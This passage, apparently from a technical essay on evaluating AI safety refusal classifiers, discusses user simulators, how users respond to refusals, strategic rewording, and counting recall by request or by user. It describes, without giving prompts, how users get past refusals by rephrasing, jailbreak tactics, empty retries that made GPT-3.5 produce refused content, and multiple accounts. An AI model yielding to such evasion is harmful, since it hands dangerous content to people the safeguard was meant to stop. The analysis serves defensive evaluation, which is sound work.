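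The second assumption looks weak. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested it on 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an AI agent. They compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 language models doing the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

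The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In a small test, the researchers gave one simulator instructions based on these findings, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulators do badly in other settings too. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and no change to the prompt made the two hard to tell apart. Changing the simulator's weights did close the gap. A provider could train a simulator on its own conversations, but these would only show how users react to the answers they received, so the simulator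 would have to extrapolate to people whose requests the system always refuses.

These studies did not test people who want to cause harm. A simulator that changes the subject after a refusal would make refusals look more final than they are. It might also fail to ask the follow-up question that turns a vague answer into usable instructions. Many language models would probably refuse to play a user who wants to poison someone. Human testers could continue some of the replayed conversations instead, although they would also be acting. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar compromise for agents, using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks.

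Copying the environment is easy in τ-bench, where each task uses a structured database, but much harder for real tasks. Errors also accumulate. If each simulated step has a 98% chance of being realistic, only about two-thirds of 20-step tasks will be realistic throughout.

Judging the finished task is also difficult. τ-bench checks whether the database ends in the expected state, but people judged 71% of the runs that failed this check to be successful. They judged 33% of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish full success from a correct refusal. An evaluator studying refusals should therefore grade the whole record of the task.

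For agents, even the assumption that a refusal causes no harm can fail. If the classifier stops an agent after it has deleted a customer's old records but before it has written the new ones, the refusal itself does damage, so Y(refuse) is another outcome to measure.

### What users do after a refusal

The best evidence on how users react to refusals comes from public chat logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the chance variation in models' refusals, described earlier, to compare how often users wrote again after a model refused or answered very similar first messages. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who wrote again, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

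For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev accounted for what they had asked. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whether or not the model refuses.

Most users who stayed in the conversation after a refusal kept trying. Among the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% used jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5% of messages after an answer that used such tactics. The difference in repeated requests is less clear, because people often ask again after an ordinary answer. Figures from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) imply that about 43% of all follow-up messages in WildChat, one of the two datasets, were new attempts at an earlier request.

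With GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and in a spot check it often produced the content it had just refused. A fixed classifier would refuse the same request every time, so users would have to change their wording.

The study also has the positivity problem. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky first messages, often so predictably that there were few comparable answers, which made the estimate too imprecise to use. Kireyev measured only the reaction to the first reply, because conversations are hard to compare once they diverge. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research platforms, so users of a consumer product might behave differently. The log doesn't record whether someone gave up or put the same question to another company's chatbot.

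Earlier refusals may change how people react to the next one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. These refusals expressed uncertainty rather than safety concerns. If safety refusals have a similar effect, a user's reaction under a strict policy may poorly predict the same user's reaction under a looser one, and the history in the formula should include every earlier refusal.

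The provider shouldn't rely on complaints to find mistaken refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that users tend to give more feedback on poor answers than on refusals.

### When the requests depend on the policy

Rewording breaks the assumption that let us cancel u. Someone who knows roughly what the classifier blocks will write differently from the start, and differently again under another threshold. The target policy then receives requests that users never sent under the logging policy.

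Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, study this problem in lending. A bank that rejects an applicant suggests several changes, such as paying off some debt, and states the chance of approval after each. The applicant may make one of the changes and reapply. With x and t for the original application and decision, and x′ and t′ for the final ones, the value of a policy is

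V(π) = Σ E[Y | t′, x′] · p_π(t′ | x′, t, x) · p_π(x′ | t, x) · p_π(t, x)

The sum runs over all possible applications and decisions. From right to left, the factors cover the first application and decision, the change the applicant makes, the final decision, and the outcome. The factor for the change, p_π(x′ | t, x), is the chance that an applicant who started at x and received decision t ends up at x′. It depends on the policy because applicants weigh the improvement in their chances against how hard the change is to make. Positivity now applies to the whole path, so if the target policy could lead someone from a first application and a rejection to a second application and an approval, the logging policy must be able to do so too.

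To estimate how likely each change is, the bank has to record the original application. Similarly, a student's chemistry question and a poisoner's disguised request might end up with identical wording. They would probably differ under a looser policy, because the poisoner would have less reason to disguise anything. The provider can't tell the two apart from a log that keeps only the final wording, so it should store the first attempt and link later ones to it.

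The rest of the method transfers less easily. In the experiments, applicants' reactions were simulated, and the estimates were right only when the assumed model of their behaviour was right. Vo and colleagues also added 1,000 applicants who could ignore the suggestions and make arbitrary changes. The resulting bias shrank as the number of ordinary applicants grew, but that isn't very reassuring for a safety filter, where a few unusual users may cause most of the harm. The researchers also assume that applicants choose from a short list of changes and reapply once, whereas chatbot users can invent any wording and retry many times.

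In the running case, suppose the 10,000 refused requests came from 2,500 users who each tried four wordings. For 1,500 of these users, the model would have given a harmful answer to each wording, so H is 6,000. On a fifth attempt, 500 of the 1,500 got past the classifier and received the 500 harmful answers in the log.

Adding H to the harmful answers in the log overstates the effect of turning the classifier off. The sum raises the total from 500 to 6,500, but someone who gets an answer at the first attempt has no reason to send four more versions. If all 1,500 users stop there, the total is 1,500. The figure of 6,000 correctly describes the logged requests, but most of those requests were sent only because the classifier refused the ones before them.

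The error can also go the other way, if news that the filter is off attracts people who had been using another system.

### Counting requests or counting users

A user might get through after a single refusal. The first request scores 0.91 and the system refuses it. The user rewords it, the new version scores 0.74, and the system gives a harmful answer. The classifier caught one of the two requests, so its recall by request is 50%, but it failed if we count by user, because the user got the answer. If the system had refused four requests before answering a fifth, recall by request would have been 80%, and the user would still have the answer.

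Here are the totals for the running case, assuming again that users stop once they have an answer.

| | Counting requests | Counting users |
|---|---|---|
| Would get a harmful answer with the classifier off | 6,500 | 1,500 |
| Stopped by the classifier | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Got a harmful answer anyway | 500 | 500 |
| Recall | 92% | 67% |

Mistaken refusals also look different when counted by user instead of by request. If a worried parent asks which cleaners are dangerous together, is refused, and gets a useful answer after rewording the question, a count of requests includes one mistaken refusal and one correct answer, while a count of users includes one person who got help after a delay. If the parent had left after the refusal, they would have received no help.

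The choice of unit also affects the error bars. Kireyev estimated that refusals by GPT-3.5 made users 8.2 percentage points more likely to write again. Treating the 29,936 conversations as independent gave a 95% interval from 6.0 to 10.3 points. Allowing for the fact that many users had several conversations widened the interval to between −5.9 and 22.2 points. The standard error grew by a factor of 6.55, so the data are about as informative as 700 independent conversations.

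Evaluators should choose the unit of analysis before they estimate, since otherwise they can pick whichever unit gives the better result. Requests are a sensible unit for adjusting a classifier's threshold. Users are a better unit for deciding whether the system keeps dangerous instructions from people who want them. For an agent, the natural unit is usually the whole task, because a harmful project can consist of steps that each look harmless.

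The evaluator should also decide in advance how long to follow each user and how to recognize a reworded request. A user who fails on Monday and succeeds on Thursday counts as stopped if follow-up lasts one day, but not if it lasts a week. Accounts are also an imperfect substitute for people, because an attacker who opens five accounts and gets the answer on the fifth would appear in the data as four users who were stopped and one who was not.
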